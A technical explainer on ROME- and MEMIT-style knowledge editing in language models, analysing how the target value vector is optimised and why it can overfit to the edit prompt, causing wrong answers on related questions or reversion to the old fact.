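# Overfitting of the Target Value Vector to the Edit Prompt in ROME-Style Knowledge Editing

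## Background on facts, keys and values in a language model

Knowledge editing means changing a single fact in a trained language model without training the model again. Some of the facts a model learns in training are wrong and others go out of date, but retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change only a few of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour). In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Most of the same group then built MEMIT, which edits many facts at once. Both are locate-then-edit methods, which pick certain layers of the model, compute a vector there that makes the model give the new answer, and change the weights so that the subject's name produces that vector.

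Knowledge editing represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changing (Microsoft, founded by, Bill Gates) to (Microsoft, founded by, Steve Jobs), where "Steve Jobs" is the new object, written o*. The new fact is deliberately false, so a model that gives it as an answer after the edit is very unlikely to have learned it beforehand. A ROME-style method computes the target value vector using one sentence template, the edit prompt, which here is "Microsoft was founded by". The edited model then has to use that vector in every other sentence about Microsoft.

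### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "Microsoft was founded by", it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the models used in much of the early editing work, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Here, a model "knows" a fact when it gives the right continuation a high probability. Editing the fact means moving that probability from "Bill Gates" to, say, "Steve Jobs".

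The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J. Every position in the text has its own vector, called the hidden state. A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state at one position after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention block contributes, and m(l) is what its MLP block contributes. This running sum is called the "residual stream". After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into next-token probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that all the components read from and write to. Later layers can therefore read a vector that an editor adds at a middle layer. But the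 sum also contains whatever the other layers have added, including anything that raises the probability of "Bill Gates".

Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. In models of this kind, attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at "Microsoft" is therefore the same in "Microsoft was founded by" as in "Microsoft is headquartered in". An edit that changes the vector at that position changes it for both prompts, and only the layers above can distinguish between them.

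### The MLP block as a memory

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix expands the hidden state into a longer vector, the nonlinear function damps some of its entries, and the second matrix maps the result back to the original length. The block's output is v = Wk, where W is the second matrix and k is the longer vector after the nonlinear function.

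In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this arithmetic as a lookup. In their account, each middle neuron has a key, which detects some pattern in the text, and a value, which favours certain next words. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the texts that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as texts about television shows or phrases ending in a range of times.

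In ROME, Meng and colleagues use the terms "key" and "value" more coarsely, treating the whole middle vector k as one key and the whole output v as one value. W is then a linear associative memory, a single matrix fitted so that multiplying it by each of many keys gives approximately that key's value. In the running example, the key is the pattern of activity that identifies Microsoft at that layer, and the value is what the layer adds to the stream about Microsoft. Many current models use a gated MLP, which computes the middle vector differently, but as *MuEdit* (2026) points out, the step from key to value is still multiplication by W.

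*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a new key retrieves a weighted sum of the values already in the matrix. The matrix has no separate slot for Microsoft that an editor could overwrite.

### Why editors write at the subject's last token

Meng and colleagues used an experiment they call causal tracing to choose where to edit the model. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its value from the first run. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came through the MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

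The subject's last token is a natural place for this because it is the first position at which the model has processed the whole name. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions to measure the effect on the prediction, and mapped hidden states to the words they favour. They found that early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included Marvel, armor and Stark. Information about the relation then reaches the final position of the prompt, where attention heads in higher layers use it to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

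On this account, the vector at "Microsoft" normally encodes many facts, and later layers select the one that matches the relation in the prompt. Those layers must be able to use an edited vector in the same way, so that the model answers "Steve Jobs" when asked who founded Microsoft but still gives the right year when asked for the founding date.

Editing results agree with the choice of position. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token, it did best at the subject's last token in the middle layers. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports that placing the edit at the last token of the question instead lowered ROME's accuracy from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original question and from 68.4% to 23.6% on paraphrases. MEMIT's accuracy fell by similar amounts. None of this proves that the fact is stored in the edited layer. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note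 in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that these methods write to the edit layer, but the fact may be stored somewhere else.

### The two steps of an edit

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, describe locate-then-edit methods as an unusual two-step form of fine-tuning. In the first step, the method keeps all the weights fixed, substitutes a trial vector at the subject's last token, and adjusts that vector by gradient descent (many small corrections, each in the direction that reduces the error) until the model continues the edit prompt with "Steve Jobs". The result is the target value vector, v*, which replaces the output of one MLP in ROME and the hidden state of a whole layer in MEMIT.

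Then comes the weight change, which needs no search because a formula gives the answer at once. ROME needs a key for Microsoft, k*, and obtains it by averaging the middle vector at the subject's last token over a set of short texts that end in the subject's name, each with a different random beginning. The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

W is the MLP's second matrix before the edit, and Ŵ is the same matrix after it. C is a matrix of how strongly the entries of ordinary keys vary together, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ turns a column into a row. Λ is a column, so the update is one column times one row, which is what "rank-one" means. Ŵ disturbs the stored associations least, measured by squared error, of all the matrices that send k* exactly to v*.

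The difference v* − Wk* is the value shift, δ: what the edit adds to the vector the unedited model would have produced. Rearranging the formula shows what the edited matrix does with any key k, whether or not it is the one the editor had in mind:

Ŵk = Wk + α δ, with α = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

The number α measures how well k matches k*. It equals 1 for k* and should be near 0 for the key of an unrelated company. So a ROME edit can only add some multiple of δ, and the words of the question can influence the result only by changing the key.

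MEMIT follows the same plan less strictly. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that MEMIT spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, each of which supplies an equal share of what is still missing. It also balances new facts against old ones, so the vector it writes is close to the target but need not equal it.

### Key failure and value failure

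An edit that passes on its own prompt can go wrong on another for two quite different reasons, and the equation above separates them.

An edit can fail because α is wrong. If a new sentence produces a key unlike k*, α is too low and the model receives little of δ. Yan and colleagues measured this in LLaMA-2 with a closely related similarity score, scaled so that the original key scores 1. Rephrasing the subject, such as writing "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", generally brought the score below 0.4, and adding a long unrelated passage to the prompt left it anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. Changing the language has a larger effect. Verma and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and found that α peaked at about 0.4 for the German version of a fact and stayed under 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. α can also be too high for a different subject. Yan and colleagues found that the keys of Michael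 Jordan and Kobe Bryant overlap, so an edit to one may affect the other. The remedy for all these failures is a better key, and Yan and colleagues propose a separately trained one.

An edit can still fail when α is close to 1. The key matches and the vector arrives at the subject's last token, but the later layers turn it into a wrong answer because the method optimized the vector for a different question. This is a value failure, and overfitting of the target value vector is one example. Better keys cannot fix a value failure, and if anything they deliver the faulty vector more reliably.

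The distinction is clearest for prompts that begin with the subject. "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft is headquartered in" give identical keys at the edited position, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the edited model completes the second prompt with "Steve Jobs", a bad key match cannot explain the error.

### Overfitting to one sentence

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here, only a single vector is trained, and the training set is one fact in one template, with some variation in the preceding text. Many different vectors would make the model produce "Steve Jobs" after "Microsoft was founded by", so success on that prompt does not show which one the search has found. Ye and colleagues suggest that a vector that succeeds on this prompt might encode that the founder of Microsoft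 is Steve Jobs, or it might encode a cruder rule to answer "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft comes up.

One symptom of overfitting is very high confidence in the new answer on the edit prompt itself. Gupta and colleagues found that the unedited GPT-2 XL gave facts it already knew an average probability of 39%, whereas facts written in by EMMET, a version of ROME for batches of edits, averaged 98%. The search therefore keeps raising the new answer's probability long after that answer has become the most likely one. This suggests overfitting, but high confidence would be harmless if it were limited to the edit prompt, and tests on other prompts are needed to find out whether it is.

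One of the two failures these tests reveal is that the edited model gives the new answer to questions where it is wrong. For example, when asked when Microsoft was founded, the edited model answers "Steve Jobs". Zhang and colleagues call this general tendency Editing Overfit. An edited model with this problem is more likely to give the new object in reply to questions that mention or imply the edited subject or relation but have a different correct answer. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) uses a narrower term, the subject-dominant shortcut, for an edited model in which the probability of the new object hardly depends on the relation once the subject is present.

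In the other failure, the model outputs "Steve Jobs" for the edit prompt but reverts to "Bill Gates" when the wording or surrounding text changes. The question "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" can expose both failures. A model that had properly incorporated the edit would output "Reed College", where Jobs studied. The output "Steve Jobs" would mean the model was giving the new answer to a question it doesn't fit, and "Harvard", where Gates studied, would mean it was still using the old fact.

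Of the two failures, the return of the old answer is harder to attribute to the value vector, because a key failure can produce the same result. If α is 0.4, the matrix outputs what it did before the edit plus only 0.4δ, which may be too little to displace Bill Gates. The old answer's return is therefore evidence of a bad value vector only if the key still matched.

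## How the target value vector is optimized and what its safeguards cover

How a target value vector behaves in other sentences depends partly on which sentences the optimization used. It uses few because an edit request contains very little. The sample request on the code page *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* has a template ("{} plays the sport of"), a subject ("LeBron James") and a new object ("football"). It has no paraphrases or other questions about James, and it does not name the sport he really plays. ROME itself adds random prefixes to vary the context, and it restrains the vector with a KL term, weight decay and a norm clamp.

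### The search, step by step

For the Microsoft edit, the ROME code works as follows:

1. Freeze every weight in the model. The only quantity that can change is the value shift δ, which starts at zero.
2. Build the training prompts by placing each random prefix before "Microsoft was founded by". If the answer has several tokens, append all but the last, so that the model has to predict "Steve" after "founded by" and "Jobs" after "founded by Steve". Add one more prompt, "Microsoft is a", for the KL term.
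3. Run all the prompts through the model. At the chosen layer, add δ to the MLP's output at the last token of "Microsoft", and let the layers above continue as usual.
4. Compute the loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the goal.
5. Stop if the loss is below 0.05 or the search is at its step limit.
6. Otherwise, calculate how the loss changes with each entry of δ, and update δ with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each entry.
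7. If δ is now too long, shorten it without changing its direction. Go back to step 3.

When the search stops, v* is the MLP's original output for the edit prompt plus δ. Because the stopping check comes before the update, a limit of 20 steps allows at most 19 updates.

Meng and colleagues' formula replaces the MLP output in every prompt with one vector z. The code instead adds the same δ to each prompt's own output, which varies because a prefix changes the hidden state at "Microsoft". This is closer to what happens after the edit, when the changed matrix adds αδ to its usual output, with a smaller α when the key matches poorly. But the search always adds the full δ, so it never tests whether that smaller multiple would be enough.

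### The loss

With the weight decay from the code included, ROME's loss is

L(δ) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_δ(o* | xⱼ + p) + λ · KL( P_δ(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) ) + β ‖δ‖ / ‖v₀‖²

Here p is the edit prompt, xⱼ is one of N prefixes, and p′ is the neutral prompt "Microsoft is a". P is the unedited model's prediction, and P_δ is its prediction with δ added. v₀ is the MLP's original output for the edit prompt, and ‖ ‖ is vector length. λ and β weight the KL term and the weight decay.

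The first part is the average negative log-probability of the new object. It is 2.3 when the model gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of 10%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.05 at 95%. For an answer of several tokens, the code averages over the tokens. The other two parts cannot be negative, so the loss falls below the stopping threshold of 0.05 only once the typical probability of the new object is above 95%. Gupta and colleagues measured an average confidence of 98% for edited facts, which is about what such a stopping rule would produce.

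The loss has no term for "Bill Gates". If "Steve Jobs" has 95% of the probability, all other answers share the remaining 5%, but only on the training prompts. A vector that outweighs what the hidden state encodes about Gates can achieve the same loss as one that removes it.

The weight decay pulls δ towards zero, the value at which the model is unedited, but its effect is probably small. Suppose v₀ has a length of 50 and δ is three quarters as long. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 37.5 / 2,500, or 0.0075. Raising the probability of "Steve Jobs" from 90% to 95% lowers the first part of the loss by 0.054, about seven times the penalty. The penalty also depends only on the length of δ, so it is the same for a shift that changes Microsoft's founder and an equally long one that promotes "Steve Jobs" as the answer to every question.

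### Random prefixes

Meng and colleagues included the prefixes "to encourage robustness under differing contexts". A prefix changes the hidden state at "Microsoft" and gives later tokens additional text to attend to. A vector that works with twenty different prefixes is less likely to depend on the details of any one of them.

An early version of the ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), lacked this safeguard. It optimized the vector on the bare edit prompt and used random texts only to compute the key. In the final version, the model generates prefixes for both steps. The appendix gives ten prefixes of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens, although the main text mentions 50 sequences of 2 to 10 tokens.

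In an ablation in the final paper, Meng and colleagues removed or changed the prefixes to see what they contribute. They used CounterFact, their benchmark of false facts, and a score that combines results on the edit prompt, on paraphrases and on the same question about other subjects. The score was 89.2 with the standard prefixes and 86.1 with none. Adding ten prefixes of 50 tokens raised it to 89.3, and using sixty short prefixes instead of twenty left it at 89.2.

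The paper presents these trials as tests of the key, but the gain of 3.1 points could come from a better key, a better value vector or both. The early version averaged the key over 50 random texts but had no prefixes in the value loss. Its three scores on GPT-2 XL have a harmonic mean of 86.2, almost the same as that of the version with no prefixes at all, which suggests that most of the gain came from the value vector. The comparison is rough because the final version also moved the edit from layer 15 to layer 18.

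The score is a weak measure of overfitting to the template because it includes no questions about the edited subject's other properties. It cannot show, for example, whether prefixes make "Steve Jobs" any less likely after "Microsoft is headquartered in". The paraphrase tests can also closely resemble the training prompts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, includes a sample record in which a paraphrase follows the unrelated sentence "It is found in the Indomalayan realm." Prefixes of a few random words help an edit hold up after a sentence like that, but they help less after a paragraph about Bill Gates, so *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) replaces them with distracting ones.

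Most importantly, the prefixes change only the text before the edit prompt. All twenty prompts continue with "was founded by" after "Microsoft", so the optimization never requires the later layers to use the new vector to answer "Who established Microsoft?" or to ignore "Steve Jobs" when the question is about headquarters. Adding more prefixes of the same kind would not change this.

### The KL term

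The KL term is the only part of the loss that involves anything other than the edited fact. Meng and colleagues say it is meant to preserve the model's understanding of the subject's "essence". The early version of the paper gives the example of an edit that changes the developer of the video game Mario Kart from Nintendo to Microsoft. The model should still treat Mario Kart as a game, but it might start to describe it as something like office software. They call this "essence drift".

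KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the sum, over every token in the vocabulary, of q log(q/p), where q is the token's probability with δ added and p is its probability in the unedited model. The sum is zero if the probabilities are unchanged, and it grows quickly when adding δ gives a substantial probability to a token that had a very low probability before.

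In the published formula, the term compares predictions for the prompt "Microsoft is a". The code instead compares both predictions at the last token of "Microsoft", where it adds δ. These are predictions of what comes immediately after the name, so the later words "is a" have no influence on the result.

Where the penalty applies matters because the model extracts a fact from the subject's vector at the last token of the prompt, not at the name. A penalty on the prediction after "Microsoft is a" would check this step for one neutral phrase. A penalty on the prediction at "Microsoft" itself does not check it, so the optimization can choose any vector that causes wrong predictions at later tokens, as long as the model still predicts "is", "has" or "announced" right after the name.

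Even as published, the check would only weakly guard against the model giving the new answer to the wrong questions. A person's name rarely follows "Microsoft is a", whatever the model encodes about Microsoft. A vector that made the model answer "Steve Jobs" to questions about the company's headquarters, founding date and products might therefore hardly change its prediction for that prompt.

The weight of the term also varies a great deal. In both versions of the ROME paper λ is 100, but Meng and colleagues list 0.0625 in the MEMIT paper as the default for ROME on GPT-J, which is 1,600 times smaller. With λ at 100, the loss cannot fall below 0.05 unless the divergence is under 0.0005. With λ at 0.0625, the divergence can be as high as 0.8. That is enough for the model to put all its probability on tokens that used to share only 45% of it. (The comparison assumes that both versions of the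 code add up the divergence in the same way.)

Neither ROME paper tests the edit without the KL term, so the term's contribution is unknown. The early version gives some evidence of how much drift remains with the larger weight. Meng and colleagues measured edited models' perplexity on the Wikipedia article about the edited subject, where higher perplexity means worse predictions. ROME raised perplexity from 12.8 to 14.1 on GPT-2 XL and from 4.8 to 6.3 on GPT-J. Some increase is normal because the article contradicts the edit. On GPT-J, however, ROME's increase was the largest of the four methods tested. Plain fine-tuning, which damaged the model badly in other ways, reached only 5.2.

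The final paper gives an example of such drift. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of Sonic Drift 2, another video game, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game "for years as a standard for Microsoft Office". Meng and colleagues comment that ROME sometimes changes the game's essence. This is very close to the failure that the KL term is meant to prevent.

### The norm clamp

The clamp sets a maximum length for the shift:

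‖δ‖ ≤ c ‖v₀‖

If an update makes δ longer than this, the code scales δ back to the limit. It rescales only δ, so the length of the whole vector can still change. With c at 0.75, the MEMIT paper's value for GPT-J, the final vector can be between 0.25 and 1.75 times its original length. Ye and colleagues describe the clamp as rescaling the whole new representation, but the MEMIT paper, like the code, defines the limit in terms of δ.

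The clamp does not restrict the direction of δ. When c is below 1, however, δ must be shorter than the original value vector, so the angle between the original and edited vectors cannot exceed arcsin(c). This limit is about 49 degrees for c = 0.75 and 17 degrees for c = 0.3, the value for GPT-NeoX. Within it, a vector with thousands of entries can still move in a vast number of directions.

ROME's learning rate of 0.5 is high enough that the clamp can determine the length of δ, beyond limiting a few extreme cases. Adam's first update changes each entry by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries, so the first update gives δ a length of about 0.5 × √4,096, or 32. If that exceeds the limit, the clamp immediately shortens δ, and the search may spend its remaining steps moving along the boundary. Ye and colleagues found that clamped vectors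 still have unusual lengths for the model, and that a lower learning rate corrects this.

The ROME paper does not discuss the clamp, and the MEMIT paper mentions it only in a sentence about implementation. Neither gives a reason for the chosen factor or tests another one.

### How MEMIT differs

MEMIT runs almost the same search on the hidden state at the last of the layers it will edit. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, so the search takes place at layer 8, where the hidden state already includes whatever earlier layers have added about Bill Gates. Meng and colleagues write the target as z = h + δ, where h is the original hidden state, and choose δ to minimize the average negative log-probability of the new object over prefixed prompts:

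(1/P) Σⱼ −log P_δ(o* | xⱼ + p)

P on the left is the number of prompts. The published formula has no KL term, but researchers who use MEMIT generally include one. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) describes the KL term as part of MEMIT's search, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives it a weight of 0.0625 on both GPT-J and LLaMA.

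Once it has the target, MEMIT works through the layers from the lowest to the highest. At layer l it asks the MLP to add

r = (z − h) / (L − l + 1)

where L is the last edited layer and h is the current hidden state there. For layers 3 to 8, the divisor falls from 6 to 1. Layer 3 takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 takes a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each contributes about the same amount. MEMIT measures the hidden states again after every layer, because a change at layer 3 also alters what layers 4 to 8 compute.

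The weight formula never delivers the full share. For one edit with key k, the change to the matrix is Δ = r kᵀ(C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹, where C₀ represents the keys of existing facts. Multiplying by k gives

Δk = r · q / (1 + q), with q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

The fraction q/(1 + q) is always below 1, and it shrinks as C₀ grows and MEMIT gives more weight to preserving old facts. In the MEMIT paper's ablation, more weight on old facts improved specificity and fluency but reduced success on both the edit prompt and paraphrases. ROME doesn't make this tradeoff, because its formula maps the chosen key exactly to v*. When Meng and colleagues made only a few edits, ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases and slightly worse on other subjects, and they suggest that ROME's exact constraint is the likely reason.

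Spreading the change across layers does not correct a poor target. Verma and colleagues point out that the requested change has the same direction at every layer and differs only in size. This is exact only if each layer delivers its whole share. If δ encodes "answer Steve Jobs whenever Microsoft comes up", MEMIT writes parts of that rule into six matrices. Improving the spreading step does not correct the target either. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* calculates more accurate targets for the individual layers but does not change the original search for the target hidden state.

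### Default settings and how they spread

All the following configurations use a learning rate of 0.5. A dash means that the source does not give a value.

| Method and model | Step limit | KL weight | Weight decay | Clamp factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, early version | 25 | 100 | 0.0015 | – | Meng and colleagues |
| ROME, final paper | 20 | 100 | 0.0015 | – | Meng and colleagues |
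| ROME, code defaults for GPT-J | 20 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | – | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 25 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.75 | *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX | 20 | – | – | 0.3 | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT, LLaMA | 25 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.9 | *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 and Mistral | 25 | 0.0625 | 0.001 | – | *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* |

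The weight decay differs by a factor of 500 between the two LLaMA configurations, and the clamp allows a shift three times as large relative to the hidden state on LLaMA as on GPT-NeoX. A result reported "for MEMIT" is therefore a result for MEMIT with one set of these values. The ablations in the MEMIT paper vary the edited layers, the type of block and the weight on old facts, but not the settings of the value search.

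The high learning rate and low step limits save time. Meng and colleagues needed about 7.4 hours to make 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, and the search for target vectors took 6.5 of them. A large step size shortens each search and does no visible harm on the edit prompt. According to Ye and colleagues, this is why most later locate-then-edit methods, including AlphaEdit, PMET and PRUNE, adopted the learning rate and the clamp without examining them.

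## Theory of why one prompt leaves the answers to others undetermined

ROME's search can stop once "Steve Jobs" has about 95% of the probability after "Microsoft was founded by". That condition does not depend on who the model says runs Microsoft, or on how it completes "Microsoft was established by". Ye and colleagues argue that this is a problem in principle, because many different edited models satisfy the same edit request, and the request gives no reason to pick the one that answers other questions correctly. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the data cannot single out one model.

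### Many edited models fit the same edit

The argument comes from *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to language models in general. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token after every possible text, but the training loss depends only on those probabilities for texts that occur in the data. If a text never occurs, two models can continue it in opposite ways and still have exactly the same loss, even with unlimited data.

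To demonstrate this, Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the numbers match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model prompts such as "abaa", which break the second rule and so never occur in training. The model still made the numbers match 43.7% of the time. They also trained two other models with an extra loss term, one on helpful examples and one on misleading ones. Both reached the same test loss as the original model but made the numbers match at very different rates.

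In knowledge editing, the method fits the model to a single sentence, such as one about who founded Microsoft. The data do not include the question "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?", so a model that fits the edit perfectly could still answer "Reed College", "Harvard" or "Steve Jobs". According to Ye and colleagues, the answer depends on inductive bias, meaning the preferences built into the method and the original model. Meng and colleagues deliberately chose some of ROME's preferences, including editing a single layer and writing at the subject's last token. Others come from engineering settings such as the learning rate.

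By this argument, fitting the edit cannot guarantee correct answers to other prompts, though those answers may still be correct. The unedited model already answers many questions about Microsoft correctly, and an edit that left those answers unchanged would be fine. A locate-then-edit method also cannot produce every model that fits the data. In ROME, the key and the original weights are fixed, so each value of δ gives exactly one edited model. The remaining question is whether different values of δ can satisfy the loss but give different answers to other prompts.

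In GPT-J, δ has 4,096 entries. With twenty prefixed prompts and a two-token answer, the first part of the loss depends on forty log-probabilities. For small changes to δ, each of these depends only on how far δ moves along one direction, so at least 4,056 independent directions leave all forty unchanged. The KL term covers the whole vocabulary and could restrict many of those directions, but in the code it constrains only the prediction at the subject's name.

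Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a related result about steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden state to change something like its formality or politeness. For a small enough vector v, the change in the model's output is approximately Jv, where the matrix J contains the output's sensitivity to each entry of the hidden state. If Jv₀ = 0 for a nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect, and behaviour alone cannot show which one a researcher has found.

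They also added random unit vectors, orthogonal to the steering vector, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The average effect on five traits was only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. If the same holds for facts, most of the spare directions do little harm in editing. For "Steve Jobs" to become the answer to another question, δ must have a substantial component in a direction that affects the answer to that question. This component most likely comes from the direction that the search must use to make the edit itself.

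An edit request also leaves open which other answers would be right. *EVEDIT* (2024) uses the term "deduction anchor" for the existing knowledge that an editor assumes will stay true. "Reed College" is the right answer to the university question only if the facts about Jobs's education stay the same. Tests of editing usually assume that everything outside the edit stays the same, but the request does not include this assumption.

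### The subject-dominant shortcut

*Causal Path Alignment* formally defines one of the bad solutions that the loss allows. An edit has converged to a subject-dominant shortcut if, in the edited model,

P(o* | s, r) ≈ P(o* | s)

The left side is the probability of the new object given the subject and the relation, and the right side is its probability given the subject alone. Under the definition, the subject's hidden state also has much more causal influence on the answer than the relation's hidden state does. The paper supports this with gradient measurements and causal tracing.

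The right side makes more sense as an average over all the relations that a prompt about Microsoft might express. It can't be the probability that "Steve Jobs" comes immediately after the word "Microsoft", because that is low before the edit and the KL term helps to keep it low. On this reading, if the edit raises the probability of "Steve Jobs" to 95% for the founder, the definition requires an average of about 95% over all relations, so the model would answer "Steve Jobs" to almost every question about the company.

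This is an extreme case, but an edited model can give wrong answers in much milder ones. Suppose that, when asked for the chief executive, the model gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of 30% and the correct name 20%. The answer is wrong, even though the relation still greatly affects the probability.

ROME's loss does not rule out even a vector that makes the model answer "Steve Jobs" to every question about Microsoft. Such a vector would fully satisfy the part of the loss that rewards the new object. The weight decay and the norm clamp limit only the vector's length, and the KL term does not check the answer to any question. *Causal Path Alignment* calls the objective "fundamentally under-constrained", because it requires the model to predict the new object but does not specify how.

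*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares editing to adversarial attacks. An attacker makes tiny changes to an input, such as an image, that keep its meaning the same but make a model give a chosen output. Editing also looks for a small change that produces a chosen output, and the edit data include no negative examples to show when the model should not give the new answer.

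They tested this with facts such as the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, which the edit changes from French to English. They made one edit with the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and another with the same prompt ending in "is not", using "English" as the target for both. They tested each edited model on both prompts, and in all four combinations the models tended to answer "English". The two prompts have identical keys, so a key failure cannot explain this.

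The clearest of these results comes from the edit that teaches the model that Darrieux's native language is not English. This agrees with what the model already had, so it should still complete the positive sentence with "French", but it tends to give "English". Completing "is not" with "English" is weak evidence on its own, because a model that has French as the right answer could naturally do the same.

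With a complete shortcut, the model would answer "Steve Jobs" however someone asked about Microsoft's founder, so the edit would at least work for paraphrases. The shortcut therefore explains why the new answer appears where it does not belong, but not why the old answer returns for paraphrases. One vector can cause both failures only if it is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others.

### A linear example

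A simple linear model shows how this can happen, and it has some basis in how language models retrieve facts. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tried to replace the computation that turns a subject's vector s into an answer with a linear formula, W_r s + b_r, where each relation r has its own matrix W_r and constant b_r. For 48% of the 47 relations they tested, the formula reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that linear functions can also map the subject's vector directly to the output direction for the answer. For companies, these functions had a ranking score of 0.58, where 1 would mean that the correct answer always came first.

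Different relations also seem to use overlapping parts of the subject's vector. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the linear formula for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Some formulas transferred with over 70% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the formulas extract broad properties, such as country or gender, rather than specific relations.

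In the example, the "lead" of "Steve Jobs" on a prompt is its score minus the score of a rival answer. The score is the logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. The rival is Bill Gates where the edit should apply, and the correct answer where it should not. The lead after an edit is

lead = m + g·δ

where m is the lead before the edit and g describes how strongly the lead responds to each entry of δ. The product g·δ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements, and the vectors have three entries instead of thousands.

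| Prompt | Rival answer | m | g | Correct lead after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Microsoft was founded by" (edit prompt) | Bill Gates | −4 | (2, 0, 0) | positive |
| "Microsoft was established by" (paraphrase) | Bill Gates | −4 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | positive |
| The paraphrase after a paragraph about Gates | Bill Gates | −6 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | positive |
| "Microsoft is led by" (another question) | Satya Nadella | −3 | (1, 0, √3) | negative |

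Every g has length 2, so the prompts are equally sensitive to δ and differ only in which directions they respond to. The example also assumes that the key matches perfectly on every prompt, so the full δ is always added.

The search uses only the edit prompt. Starting from zero, ordinary gradient descent moves δ only along the first axis, because movement along the other two does not change the loss. Suppose it reaches (4, 0, 0). The next table gives the leads for this shift and three alternatives.

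| δ | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Paraphrase after distracting context | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | +4 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +1 |
| (8, 0, 0) | +12 | +5.6 | +3.6 | +5 |
| (4, 1, −1) | +4 | +2.4 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| (4, −1, 1) | +4 | −0.8 | −2.8 | +2.7 |

A lead of 4 makes "Steve Jobs" about 55 times as likely as "Bill Gates". If these were the only possible answers, "Steve Jobs" would have a probability of 98%, enough for ROME's search to stop. But the shift (4, 0, 0) causes both failures. The old answer returns after the paragraph about Gates, and "Steve Jobs" is more likely than the correct answer when the prompt is about who leads Microsoft.

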